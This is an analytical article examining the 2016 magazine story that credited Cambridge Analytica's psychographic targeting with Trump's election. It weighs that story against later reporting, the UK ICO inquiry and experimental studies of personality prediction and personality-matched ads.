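# "The Data That Turned the World Upside Down": the article that credited Cambridge Analytica with Trump's 2016 win

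## What the article claimed, in German and in English

"Ich habe nur gezeigt, dass es die Bombe gibt" ("I only showed that the bomb exists") is a magazine article by Hannes Grassegger and Mikael Krogerus about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The Swiss weekly Das Magazin published it on 3 December 2016, less than a month after Trump's victory. The article suggested that the firm had helped Trump win by predicting voters' personalities from data about them and matching political messages to those personalities. On 28 January 2017, Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, published an English version, *The Data That Turned the World Upside Down* (Grassegger and Krogerus, 2017), which changed several of the central claims.

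Grassegger covered technology for Das Magazin. In 2014 he published a book arguing that individuals should be the sole owners of their data, according to the biographical entry *Hannes Grassegger*. Krogerus was his colleague at the magazine. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician and data-rights campaigner, did additional research. Grassegger also reprinted the English text on his own website, in *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016), with the same date as the German text.

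The article offered an explanation when people wanted one. Every prominent forecast had made Hillary Clinton the favourite, and a writer complained in The Outline's *How hyper-targeted psychometric data may have helped Trump win* that there was still "no satisfactory explanation" of why, then offered the Swiss story as a possible one. A campaign fought through private Facebook messages seemed to explain both the result and the surprise, but it explains the surprise less well than it seems to. Pollsters ask people how they mean to vote, so polls should still pick up minds changed in private, unless they changed very late or the ads mainly affected who turned out.

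### From Facebook Likes to the White House

The argument starts from the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. The model describes a person by five scores: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (how easily someone gets upset). The initials spell OCEAN. Psychologists usually get the scores from a questionnaire with statements such as "I panic easily".

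Michal Kosinski, a Polish-born psychologist, came to Cambridge University in 2008 for his doctorate and later moved to Stanford. At Cambridge he joined David Stillwell, whose Facebook app MyPersonality let people fill in a personality questionnaire and, if they agreed, share their profile data with researchers. It collected more than 6 million test results and 4 million profiles, according to *Michal Kosinski*, a portrait by Morgan (2018) for Times Higher Education. By comparing the scores with the profiles, the researchers could work out which Likes went with which traits. For example, followers of Lady Gaga tended to be extraverts, and people who liked philosophy tended to be introverts. A single Like is weak evidence, but a model that combines hundreds of them can estimate the personality of someone who has never seen the questionnaire. Anyone with the estimates can also search them for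 a particular type of person, such as all anxious fathers, which is why Grassegger and Krogerus called Kosinski's invention a sort of "people search engine".

The article then linked the method to Trump's victory. According to the article, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge, took the method to SCL, the British group that set up Cambridge Analytica in 2013. Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, said that his firm had profiled every adult in the United States, and Trump's campaign reportedly sent voters messages tailored to their profiles.

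The evidence for Kogan's part is fairly good. He approached Kosinski in early 2014 to ask for access to the MyPersonality database on behalf of a company he would not at first name. When he finally named SCL, Kosinski looked it up, found that it specialised in influencing elections, and broke off contact after further research. Kosinski came to suspect that Kogan had rebuilt the tool to sell it. Grassegger and Krogerus based the claim that SCL had learned of the method through Kogan on a Guardian report of December 2015 and on internal company documents. However, Kosinski writes on his website that he was behind the first press report on Cambridge Analytica, in 2015. If he means the Guardian's, which seems likely, one of the article's two supporting sources was not independent of Kosinski, its main witness. The link between Kogan and SCL was still real. Kogan's own app harvested data from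 up to 87 million Facebook profiles, according to UC Davis' *Facebook–Cambridge Analytica data scandal*.

The article relied on Nix for its account of what the firm did with its data. On 19 September 2016, he spoke at the Concordia Summit, a conference in New York, about the psychographics his firm sold, which sorted people by psychological traits instead of by age, sex, income or place. He told the audience that sending all women or all African Americans the same message was "a really ridiculous idea". His firm bought personal data from commercial brokers (shopping, cars, club memberships, magazines, churches), joined them to Republican voter rolls and online data, and calculated a Big Five profile for each of 220 million people so that it could fit the message to the profile. Nix gave two examples of messages promoting gun rights. The one for neurotic and conscientious voters showed a burglar's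 hand smashing a window, and the one for agreeable voters who disliked novelty showed a man and a child shooting ducks at sunset.

A model can assign anyone a score, whether or not it is accurate, so the number of profiles does not indicate their quality. Grassegger and Krogerus reported no test of the accuracy of the firm's scores.

The article's argument is weakest where it turns to Trump. The control panel that Nix used on stage to narrow Iowa's voters down to one named man came from Senator Ted Cruz's earlier campaign. For Trump, the article says that his team tested 175,000 variations of its ads on the day of the third presidential debate, with different headings, colours and captions. (The University of Warwick's *Facebook political advertising boosted Trump turnout by up to ten per cent* gives the same number for the whole campaign.) A campaign can run such tests by counting clicks,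 without any data on personality. The article also says that the campaign spread news in Miami's Little Haiti district about the Clinton Foundation's failures after the Haitian earthquake, and that it aimed "dark posts", Facebook ads that only selected users can see, at African Americans, with footage of Clinton apparently calling black men predators. The campaign chose these messages by neighbourhood and race, which is the practice Nix had ridiculed.

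Only two statements in the article tie personality profiles directly to Trump's campaign. The first is that canvassers used an app that showed them the personality types of the residents at each home, and the second is that Cambridge Analytica had divided the population into 32 such types. The article gives no source for either.

### The scientist and his bomb

Few readers will have noticed the gap, because the article tells one man's story. It opens in a Zurich hotel room on the morning after the election, where Kosinski watches Trump celebrate on television and suspects that his own research played a part. It closes at Stanford with angry emails in his inbox and his defence: "I did not build the bomb. I only showed that it exists." Early on, the article says that of Kosinski, Nix and Trump, one made a digital revolution possible, one carried it out and one profited. It then relies on the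 order of events in Kosinski's life in place of evidence of cause and effect. He makes a discovery, a stranger asks for it, and a firm with Cambridge in its name is linked first to Brexit and then to Trump, each time confirming his fears.

The bomb metaphor makes it easy to assume that the method caused Trump's win. Kosinski said only that the method exists. He had no inside knowledge of the Trump campaign, so his hunch in a hotel room is evidence only of what he feared.

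In *The tide rolls in* (2017), a discussion on the website MetaFilter that began three days before Motherboard's version appeared, people argued over an earlier English translation. One of them compared it with a New York Times article from November 2016 and found nearly the same facts in both. This reader thought the Swiss reporters' contribution was the academic drama of Kosinski and his rival.

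The article also rearranges dates for dramatic effect. In Grassegger and Krogerus's account, Kosinski's model can already judge people better than their partners can when he publishes his findings. Facebook phones him that day with both a legal threat and a job offer, and weeks later it makes Likes private by default. According to Morgan, Facebook changed that setting within weeks of a 2013 paper, but the comparison with spouses comes from a 2015 paper. The article's most unsettling result had therefore not yet been published when Kogan made his approach in early 2014.

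"The Data That Turned the World Upside Down" described psychometrics as "sometimes also called psychographics". Psychometrics is the measurement of psychological traits, an academic field with standards for what counts as a valid test, while psychographics, which anyone may sell, is a way of dividing up an audience. Treating the terms as synonyms also gives the firm's product the credibility of the scientist's research.

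Kosinski has since distinguished his research from Cambridge Analytica's work. He still defends the research, and believes that psychological targeting works. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business in 2018 that most of his studies "have been intended as warnings". But he described Cambridge Analytica to Morgan as "novices who didn't know what they were doing" and rated the targeting done for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton a few levels higher. That assessment fits poorly with the article's suggestion that the firm may have decided an election by using his discovery.

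### What changed in English

Most of the revisions for Motherboard made the article more cautious. In German, Grassegger and Krogerus had written that the firm's procedure was "identisch" (identical) with Kosinski's models. In the English version, it "looks quite similar". Nix's own description supports the weaker wording, since he spoke of Facebook as one ingredient among several, alongside broker data and voter rolls, while Kosinski's best-known models worked from Likes. The difference matters because every published result about Kosinski's models would also have applied to Cambridge Analytica's if the procedures were identical, whereas a merely similar procedure still had to be tested.

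The boldest sentence in the German version said that Trump had often railed against science but had probably won the election thanks to it. "The Data That Turned the World Upside Down", the English version, instead asks whether statisticians using the new method might have helped win the election, and says only that Trump "used a highly scientific approach in his campaign".

The article also included some doubt from the Cruz side. In December 2015, Cruz's team had credited its rise to psychological data analysis, and the campaign paid the firm at least $5.8 million. But a political client told the trade paper Advertising Age that the Cambridge staff placed with the campaign were "like an extra wheel", while praising the firm's voter modelling as "excellent". Most data firms sell voter modelling, which does not need personality scores.

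The English version includes, near its end, a statement that Cambridge Analytica issued after the German publication, saying that "Psychographics was hardly used at all." If this is true, it removes the link between the 220 million profiles and Trump's messages, and the article no longer explains his victory. It is hard to know how far to believe the statement, because in it the firm also denied using any data from Facebook, although Nix had told the two reporters that it did. The case for personality targeting therefore rests largely on a salesman's boast, and the case against it in the article rests on a denial by a company under attack. The article does not try to reconcile the two.

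The revision left the English article's introduction with a stronger claim about Brexit than the rest of the article supports. The introduction still calls the firm "integral" to the Brexit campaign. A few paragraphs later, the article says only that the firm worked at a very early stage for Leave.EU, one of the groups campaigning to leave, and further down it concedes that the depth of the firm's involvement "remains unclear".

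In the line beneath the headline, Motherboard originally put the claim about Trump's victory as a question. By February 2020, the article's summary on Vice's site described how the firm had used "your Facebook data" to help Trump's campaign, and Grassegger's own copy has the same line. The later wording makes a weaker claim, that the firm helped the campaign rather than won it the election, but presents it as fact.

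### The 1,400 per cent

The article's only experimental evidence for an effect on behaviour is a study that Kosinski was then preparing with Sandra Matz. According to the German version, personality targeting raised the conversion rate by 1,400 per cent. A conversion is whatever an advertiser wants people to do after seeing an ad, and Grassegger and Krogerus explained it as making a purchase or going to vote. According to a footnote, the figure came from internet ads for a consumer product, so it did not measure voting. The study compared ads written to suit the recipient's personality with ads written to suit the opposite personality.

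That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because a campaign without personality data sends everyone a general ad, not a mismatched one. Suppose that out of 10,000 people, ten buy after a general ad, twelve after a matched ad and two after a mismatched ad. The matched ad then beats the mismatched one by 500 per cent and the general one by 20 per cent, but the advertiser gains only the 20 per cent. A large percentage increase can also mean few extra sales when there were few buyers to begin with. An increase from one buyer in 10,000 to fifteen is a rise of 1,400 per cent, but it adds only 0.14 of a percentage point.

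The passage changed again in English. It now referred to products and consumers instead of voting, which was an improvement, but it unhelpfully left out the mismatched ads. It also lost the per cent sign, so it said that marketers could attract "up to 1,400 more conversions". That count means nothing unless one knows how many people saw the ads. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, quoted the figure with the per cent sign, but the copy on Grassegger's website still lacked it in March 2025.

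The study seems to be the one that appeared later in 2017, as a columnist noted in Mumbrella's *Did a short research paper just unlock Facebook’s psychometric blackbox?*. The numbers were lower by then, with Matz and Kosinski reporting up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases.

### The "clues"

Grassegger and Krogerus asked outright how far psychometric methods had influenced the result. Cambridge Analytica would not give them proof that its work had any effect, and they acknowledged that the question might be impossible to answer. They then wrote, "And yet there are clues", and listed some. A clue is evidence of the firm's influence only if it would have been less likely without the firm, and the list does badly on that test.

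The article first cites Cruz's surprising rise in the Republican primaries. He won the Iowa caucuses, where religious conservatives carry great weight. Mike Huckabee and Rick Santorum, who had much the same appeal, won there in 2008 and 2012, before Cambridge Analytica existed. Cruz then lost the nomination to Trump, who had not yet hired the firm. Ben Carson, another of its clients, lost too. If Cruz's rise is evidence for the firm's powers, these defeats must be evidence against them, but the article does not take the defeats into account.

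More people voted in rural areas, where Trump's promises on trade and immigration had obvious appeal and support for the Republicans had been growing for years. Fewer African Americans voted early, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, parts of North Carolina had cut back their early-voting sites, and some people who did not vote early may have voted on election day. The campaign did try to keep black voters at home, according to a senior official who spoke to Bloomberg of "suppressing" their vote. But it targeted the posts it used for this by race, so even if they worked, they would not show that personality profiles did.

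Trump's low spending is stranger evidence of Cambridge Analytica's influence, since it is consistent with any inexpensive cause of victory. News channels gave him constant free coverage. He had also spent little in the primaries, when Cambridge Analytica was working for his rival.

The last clue, that Trump put far more into digital advertising relative to television than Clinton did, has some substance. His campaign reportedly spent $44 million on Facebook against her $28 million, and according to research publicised by the University of Warwick, targeted Facebook ads raised turnout among core Republicans by up to ten per cent. Even if that is right, the finding is about Facebook advertising, which the campaign could have bought without Cambridge Analytica or the Big Five. One participant in *The tide rolls in* had already made this distinction in January 2017, guessing that the firm was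 "probably snake oil" and that cheap Facebook ads may have won Trump the election.

None of the clues includes a comparison, though the campaign could have made one. It could have picked voters at random, sent half of them messages fitted to their predicted personality and the other half its ordinary targeted ads, and then checked the public voter files to see who had voted. Because ballots are secret, it would have needed a survey to find out how they voted. Grassegger and Krogerus had no such trial to report. They knew what had happened with Cambridge Analytica working for the campaign, but they couldn't know what would have happened if Trump had hired a different firm.

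## What reporting, testimony and official inquiries found

Criticism began within two days. On 5 December 2016 Dennis Horn, a commentator for the German broadcaster WDR, wrote that hardly any article had turned up so often in his social media feeds. He thought the story fitted too well, with its tragic hero, scapegoat and reason for Trump's victory, and he wanted journalists to examine such a convenient text two, three or four times before believing it. *Digitaler Demos*, a German study of the debate about data in election campaigns, quotes his comment at length. The story's convenience was a good reason to check it, but didn't prove it false.

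On 10 December Grassegger and Krogerus conceded in the Zurich daily Tages-Anzeiger that they had put things in exaggerated terms ("überspitzt formuliert"). The admission concerned substance as well as style, because the article's boldest wording expressed its boldest claim, that Trump had probably won thanks to science.

Nosthoff and Maschewski (2017), in *Democracy as Data*, thought that the pressure had led the two reporters to play down their work even where this may not have been necessary. Critics had said that the firm's technology was not yet accurate and that Clinton had probably used something similar. Nosthoff and Maschewski answered that such systems improve with use, and that a method is more worrying if both sides have it. These are fair points about the dangers of profiling voters, but neither shows that profiling elected Trump. *Democracy as Data* also quoted Grassegger telling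 the broadcaster BR that Cambridge Analytica was an "absolutely opportunistic" actor, which, if true, is a reason to doubt its chief executive's claims about what it could do.

Kosinski has distanced himself from the firm, but he lists the article on his website as the most widely discussed German press article of 2016. In 2018 he told Morgan that Cambridge Analytica was "not such a dangerous actor" compared with governments and more serious companies. He called its staff novices partly because they talked about their methods in public, which is a criticism of their discretion rather than their models.

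The mathematician Cathy O'Neil also rejected the story, although the article had cited her comparison of Trump to an algorithm that follows its audience's reactions. In *The Trump 'secret sauce' turned out to be just ketchup*, O'Neil (2017) argued that his campaign's supposed edge had long existed.

### Karpf's three requirements

Dave Karpf, who studies online political campaigning at George Washington University, asked what a campaign would need before it could do what the article described. Civic Hall published his essay, *Will the Real Psychometric Targeters Please Stand Up?*, on 1 February 2017, and Machine Learning Times' *Election Analytics Falacies* reprints the core of it. Karpf accepted the psychology but doubted that Cambridge Analytica had solved the practical problems. He called the firm the Theranos of political data, after the start-up whose blood tests did not work.

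A campaign would first need personality data on the whole electorate. Nix claimed to have it, but his firm said in a statement that it used no Facebook data and hardly any psychographics, so Karpf could not see where the data would have come from. Someone would then have to match the data to a national voter file. Karpf cited Daniel Kreiss's book *Prototype Politics* to show that the Republican file was still unfinished in 2016, and pointed out that the other Republican firms whose help Cambridge Analytica would have needed were playing down its role. Finally, the campaign would need people to write the messages. Eitan Hersh had argued in *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) that every extra segment of voters means another message to write and test, and Trump had a tiny communications staff. Karpf thought that even with 32 personality types to work from, they would have sent everyone the same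 message.

The best later evidence is a letter that Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sent to a parliamentary committee on 2 October 2020. To reconstruct how SCL and Cambridge Analytica used personal data, the ICO (2020) had interviewed witnesses and examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Several senior figures refused to talk to it.

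Karpf was partly right about the personality data. In September 2015 the firm held "psychographic inventories" on 30 million people, about one in seven of the 220 million adults Nix said he had profiled. It could use models to guess the traits of the rest, which may be what Nix meant. But the ICO thought the models were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build them. This is a common problem, because a model can pick up quirks in its training data that other people don't share.

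He was wrong in thinking the matching was too hard. Kogan's company and SCL matched about 30 million voters by name, date of birth and location. The resulting record could show a person's voter ID, address, likely party and predicted personality traits.

He somewhat overstated what a campaign would need, since it could divide its audience into two groups, as Nix's gun ads did, instead of 32. But his point about writers still holds. The ICO described data and models, but no stock of messages written for different personalities. Rolling Stone's *What a Cambridge Analytica Executive Told Us About Its Campaign Strategy* reported that the firm sent only twelve people to work for Trump, six of them on the data science team.

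The ICO also compared SCL's marketing material with the firm's files, and thought the claim of "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans" may have been an exaggeration. The firm's voter files had about 50 data points on each of 160 million people. One collection of consumer data had about 500 on each of 160 million, and another had 3,000 on each of 100 million. At most 30 million people could have been in all of these and in the Facebook data, and the firm would have had roughly 4,100 data points on each of them. The ICO's list was incomplete, but the missing files would have had to be very large to make the claim true.

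The ICO found that the company's methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". Staff downloaded free software libraries, tried the ready-made algorithms in them and looked for the combination that predicted best. Internal messages showed that some of them doubted the results and worried about what the company was telling outsiders. These findings undermine Nix's talk of "our secret sauce", but they don't prove that the firm's targeting failed, because ordinary methods can work well.

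### The Facebook data

In a statement that Grassegger and Krogerus printed, Cambridge Analytica denied using Facebook data. The firm had a motive to deny it, because Facebook had told the Guardian in 2015 that it was investigating whether the firm had obtained users' data improperly.

In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told The Observer that the firm had taken millions of American voters' profiles without authorisation. The ICO later confirmed most of the story. About 300,000 people had used Kogan's app, a personality quiz called thisisyourdigitallife. The app also collected data on their Facebook friends, unless the friends had blocked this in their settings. Including these friends, Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell SCL the data or the scores it modelled from them. The firm received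 data covering about 30 million registered voters in the United States, not all 87 million profiles.

Cambridge Analytica's staff searched its servers for Kogan's data in early 2016 and began deleting it. But in April 2017, around the time Nix certified to Facebook that everything was gone, they were still removing more from linked databases and backups, including a database named "kogan_import". The firm therefore still had some of the data when it issued its denial in December 2016. It may have stopped using the data by then, but the denial was misleading at best, and the article was right that the firm had worked with Facebook data.

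It is much less clear that Trump's campaign benefited. WGBH's *What Did Cambridge Analytica Do During the 2016 Election?* (2018) reports that people from both the Cruz and the Trump campaigns said they never used the data, though during a scandal they would probably have denied it anyway. The ICO suspected that some of the data had been used in the presidential campaign, but could not determine which data, if any, the firm had used where. Euronews' *Cambridge Analytica 'could not have swayed election'* (2018) reports that Kogan said people had "extremely exaggerated" the data's accuracy. He was under attack for harvesting it and had an interest in making it look harmless, although he was also criticizing his own product.

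### Psychographics in Trump's campaign

Most of the people who worked on the campaign and have spoken about it say the campaign did not target voters by personality. Matt Oczkowski, who led Cambridge Analytica's team on the campaign, told Taggart this in February 2017 for the BuzzFeed News report *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out About*. Other insiders praised the firm's data scientists but said its executives had overstated its role.

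A month later the New York Times published "Data Firm Says 'Secret Sauce' Aided Trump; Many Scoff". According to Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* (2018), the firm's executives admitted in the Times article that they had not used psychographics for Trump. The firm had also claimed in October 2016 to have 50 clients in that year's elections, but its spokesman now accepted that the true number was the dozen in federal records.

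Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, also denied using psychographics. He had an interest in the matter, since credit given to Cambridge Analytica for the victory might otherwise have gone to him, but the details of his side's account are plausible. The campaign used the firm's data for about a month, in July 2016, because the Republican National Committee was not yet sharing its own, according to emptywheel's *Trump's Campaign Didn't Use Cambridge Analytica's Pyschographics. Did His SuperPAC?* (2017). PolitiFact found that the campaign then reportedly relied on the committee's voter files to find likely supporters, while the firm kept providing other services. A source close to the operation told WGBH that the firm's staff had worked on online fundraising, reaching undecided voters and getting supporters to the polls.

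According to *Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant*, Nix first claimed to have used psychographics for Trump, then later said the firm had used them only for Cruz and for foreign and commercial clients. In 2018 Britain's Channel 4 secretly filmed him claiming credit for all of the campaign's research, data and targeting to someone he thought was a potential client. WHYY's *In hidden-camera exposé, Cambridge Analytica executives boast of role in Trump win* reported that executives also said on camera that their work had won Trump the election by 40,000 votes in three states. Almost anything could have decided a result that close, and the firm's work is only one possibility.

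Cruz's campaign did use the psychological data in Iowa, but it came to distrust the firm. Kroll (2018) reported in Mother Jones that the campaign had put Cambridge Analytica in charge of its whole digital operation, expecting to run it with a program called Ripon. In August 2015 one of the firm's consultants confessed that Ripon "doesn't exist", according to several former staffers. The campaign thought it had bought the program, but it had been paying for its development. A former official compared the arrangement to "an internal Ponzi scheme". The ICO found that SCL had hired a Canadian company, AggregateIQ, to build Ripon for the 2014 elections, and that AggregateIQ was working on similar software during the 2016 primaries. These findings fit the staffers' account fairly well, though people from a losing campaign may want someone to blame.

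One reason Trump's campaign also hired the firm may be Robert Mercer, the billionaire who financed it and backed Cruz and later Trump. Some clients used the firm mainly to win Mercer's favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Was Cambridge Analytica a digital Svengali or snake-oil salesman?* (2018). Cruz's officials told Kroll that they could not just fire it, partly because the Mercers would have been unhappy. The firm's client list is therefore weak evidence that its methods worked.

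Two former employees gave more alarming accounts. One of them, Wylie, said the firm had used Facebook data to find Americans' unconscious biases and write messages that would trigger their anxieties, according to The New Republic's *How Political Campaigns Are Messing With Your Mind*. He is a good witness to how the firm got its data, because he was there. But he left in 2014, before Trump entered the race, so he could not have seen the firm's work for Trump.

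Brittany Kaiser worked at Cambridge Analytica through the election. Democracy Now! reported that she began publishing internal documents in January 2020, after writing a book with a subtitle about how big data, Trump and Facebook "broke democracy". Her job was to win business for the firm, so she knew its sales pitches firsthand. Company documents can show what the firm planned and sold, but its claims of success are no more reliable in a presentation to clients than in an interview with Das Magazin.

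Even so, the denials do not rule out personality targeting on Trump's behalf. The ICO recovered evidence suggesting that someone had used similar models, "based on the predicted personality traits and other measures", with Republican National Committee data, which Trump's campaign relied on. It did not say who had done this or for which campaign. The denials also cover only the official campaign, and Cambridge Analytica worked for a super PAC too, a group that may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it does not coordinate with the candidate. The super PAC, backed mainly by Mercer, attacked Clinton as corrupt, and emptywheel asked in 2017 whether the psychographics had been used there.

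The ICO's data protection inquiry could not have settled whether any of this changed votes. It examined the firm's computers and emails to find out whether companies had handled personal data lawfully. Those records could show what the firm believed about a voter and perhaps which ad it sent, but not how that person voted or would have voted without the ad.

### Brexit

The English article called Cambridge Analytica "integral" to the Brexit campaign, but by March 2017 the firm was denying any part in it. A spokesman told the New York Times that neither Cambridge Analytica nor SCL had done any work for Leave.EU, paid or unpaid, although Nix had once said his firm helped "supercharge" the group's social media campaign. Leave.EU's communications director, Andy Wigmore, contradicted the spokesman in the Guardian. He said the firm had taught his group to build voter profiles and collect masses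 of data from Facebook, and had done so for free after Mercer introduced them. *Digitaler Demos* prints both accounts. British authorities were already investigating the firm's role, so it had a reason to deny any involvement, while Wigmore had little reason to invent free help.

The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica did a limited amount of early work for Leave.EU, analysing membership data from the anti-EU party UKIP, and that this work does not seem to have gone further. Kogan's Facebook data could not have played a part, because he gave the firm data about American voters. These findings agree with the cautious paragraphs of the English article but contradict its introduction.

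Many newspapers reported that the ICO had found no connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. Byline Times (2020) objected that the ICO's letter was limited in scope and that the press had misreported it. That is fair, since the letter describes a connection. Byline Times also said that informed inquirers had never alleged a connection, but in 2018 The Observer had introduced Cambridge Analytica as a firm that worked with "the winning Brexit campaign".

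Some of the suspicion arose because of AggregateIQ, which also worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU. The ICO found that AggregateIQ was very close to SCL, which had paid some of AggregateIQ's Facebook bills directly, though AggregateIQ says it was only a contractor. For Vote Leave, AggregateIQ used a standard Facebook advertising service to find users who resembled people whose personal data the campaign had supplied.

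### Discouraging Black voters

The firm's statement also denied any "efforts to discourage any Americans from casting their vote". In September 2020 Channel 4 News reported on a database from Trump's 2016 campaign that covered almost 200 million Americans. In 16 contested states, the campaign had sorted voters into eight groups, one of which it called "Deterrence". Black Americans were heavily overrepresented in that group, which included 3.5 million of them. Oczkowski had publicly described its members as people the campaign hoped would not turn out.

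Trump's campaign dismissed the report, and Parscale had earlier said he was almost certain that the campaign had never targeted African Americans with ads. The database is better evidence than these denials because the campaign made it for its own use, before it had to defend its conduct. The database also supports the official who had told Bloomberg about suppressing votes, and on this point the article's account was more accurate than the firm's.

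However, the label shows only what the campaign wanted, not which ads these people saw or whether the ads kept anyone from voting. Black turnout fell from about 67 per cent in 2012 to about 60 per cent in 2016, but it would probably have fallen anyway because Obama was not on the ballot.

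## Experiments on personality targeting and political persuasion

Unlike a campaign's records, an experiment can show whether an ad changed anyone's vote. For personality targeting to win an election, Facebook data must reveal personality accurately enough to be useful, an ad written for someone's personality must work better on them than an ordinary ad, and that advantage must extend from clicks to votes. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, mostly since the article appeared.

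### Predicting personality from Likes

Grassegger and Krogerus wrote that Kosinski's model needed an average of 68 Likes to predict skin colour with 95 per cent accuracy, sexual orientation with 88 per cent and party with 85 per cent. The figures come from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which compared the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers with their profiles and test results. The party figure means that, given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model can tell which is which 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is easier than labelling 85 out of 100 people with the right party, which is what most readers will have taken the figure to mean.

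Sorting people one at a time is harder, because there is no second person for comparison. If the two parties are equal in size and their members' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the same model sorts about 77 per cent of people correctly. When the groups differ greatly in size, the two measures can give very different results. About 4 per cent of the men in the sample were gay according to their profiles, so a model that labelled every man straight would be right about 96 per cent of the time but do no better than chance on pairs.

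Personality is harder to predict than race or party. Kosinski and his co-authors reported correlations between predicted and actual scores (0 is useless, 1 is perfect) of 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (Cutler and Kulis, 2018) used the text of people's posts instead of their Likes and did about equally well, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

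A campaign could use predicted personality scores to classify voters as above or below the median on one trait. If actual and predicted scores are jointly normal with correlation r, it would classify a share of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π correctly. A correlation of 0.4 gives 63 per cent and 0.3 gives 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the traits and the model's errors are independent of each other, the 2013 correlations imply that the campaign would classify about 9 per cent of people correctly on all five traits (0.64 × 0.63 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60), compared with 3 per cent by chance.

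Cambridge Analytica's 32 personality types may have come from dividing each of five traits into a high and a low half, which gives 32 combinations. If so, and if its model was about as accurate as Kosinski's, the app that reportedly showed canvassers each resident's type would have shown the wrong type about nine times out of ten. Many of those types would have been wrong on only one or two traits.

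The article's most striking claim was that 300 Likes reveal more about people than their partners know. In the 2015 paper behind this claim, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported an average correlation of 0.56 for the computer's judgements and 0.49 for those of Facebook friends. The computer's result was better than the 2013 results, but with a correlation of 0.56 it would still place about 31 per cent of people on the wrong side of the median for any one trait. It beat friends partly because their judgements weren't very accurate either.

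Cambridge Analytica got its personality scores from Kogan, who later criticized their accuracy. In an email to colleagues, printed in The Outline's *Read the full Kogan email*, he put the correlation at around 0.3 for all five traits and said the scores were six times more likely to be wrong about all of a person's traits than right about all of them. According to AdExchanger's *Kogan*, the scores were right about every trait for around 1 per cent of users and wrong about every trait for 5 or 6 per cent.

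Kogan's figures are about what one would expect from a weak model that contains some information, so The Outline was mistaken in taking them to mean that the model was no better than flipping a coin. Kogan did not define "wrong" in the email, but his figures fit a test that divides each trait into low, middle and high thirds. Under the same assumptions as before, with a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 per cent of people would get a fully correct profile and 6.5 per cent a fully wrong one. With guessing, the figures would be 0.4 per cent and 13 per cent.

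He also argued that using the scores for microtargeting could only hurt a campaign. A weak model places most people near the average, so he had spread the scores out to look more realistic, which made the errors larger than if he had called everyone average. The mean squared error, in units of the trait's variance, is 1 for calling everyone average and 2 − 2r, or 1.4, for the spread-out scores. But spreading the scores out doesn't change their order, and a campaign that wants to send one ad to the more anxious half of its voters needs only the order. It would place 60 per cent of voters in the correct half.

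Nobody outside the project can check Kogan's figures, but they are close to the published results for similar models. The Conversation's *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked* adds that likes reveal age, sex, race and party much better than personality, so the voters such a model labels as neurotic and closed to novelty may simply be older, less educated Republican men. A campaign can find most of those men in an ordinary voter file.

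### Matching ads to personality

Kosinski had previewed a study for the article, citing a figure of 1,400 per cent. It was published in November 2017 as *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers ran three advertising campaigns that reached 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used interests as a stand-in. In the MyPersonality data, for example, people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts and people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts.

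In the first experiment, British women saw ads for a beauty retailer written for either extraverts or introverts. The second advertised a crossword app to people who were either high or low in openness. In both, some people saw the ad that matched their personality and others saw the ad that didn't. The third experiment promoted a puzzle game to players of similar games, who were introverted on average. It compared the company's usual ad, which promised intense action, with a quieter one about winding down after a hard day.

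| Product | Comparison ad | Bought or installed after comparison ad | Bought or installed after matched ad | Relative gain | Extra sales or installs per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Mismatched | 0.010% | 0.015% | 54% | 5 |
| Crossword app | Mismatched | 0.51% | 0.66% | 31% | 154 |
| Puzzle game | Company's usual ad | 0.32% | 0.37% | 15% | 50 |

The largest relative gain from matching ads to personality was 54 per cent, for the beauty ads, where sales were rarest. This was far below the 1,400 per cent reported in the article. The beauty ads reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, and matching produced about one more purchase for every 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks on these ads, though it raised clicks by 38 per cent for the crossword app and 30 per cent for the game. The crossword result came mainly from people low in openness,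 while those high in openness installed the app about equally often whichever ad they saw.

Only the puzzle game experiment compared a matched ad with the advertiser's ordinary one, and the matched ad produced 15 per cent more installs. Everyone in the matched group saw the same quiet ad, so this gain did not require individual profiles. The quiet ad may also have been better for any audience, although Matz and her co-authors had some evidence that this did not fully explain the gain.

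The researchers considered their estimates conservative because they had targeted each person by a single Like, and a fuller profile should be more accurate. However, they had picked the Likes with the most extreme personality scores. Most people are nearer the middle and might respond less to a matched ad.

A more serious objection is that the studies were not randomised experiments, as Eckles, Gordon and Johnson pointed out in a 2018 reply. An advertiser tells Facebook whom it would like to reach, but the budget rarely covers all of them. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) explains that Facebook then picks the users most likely to do what the advertiser wants. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, and one may sell more because Facebook showed it to people who were more likely to buy.

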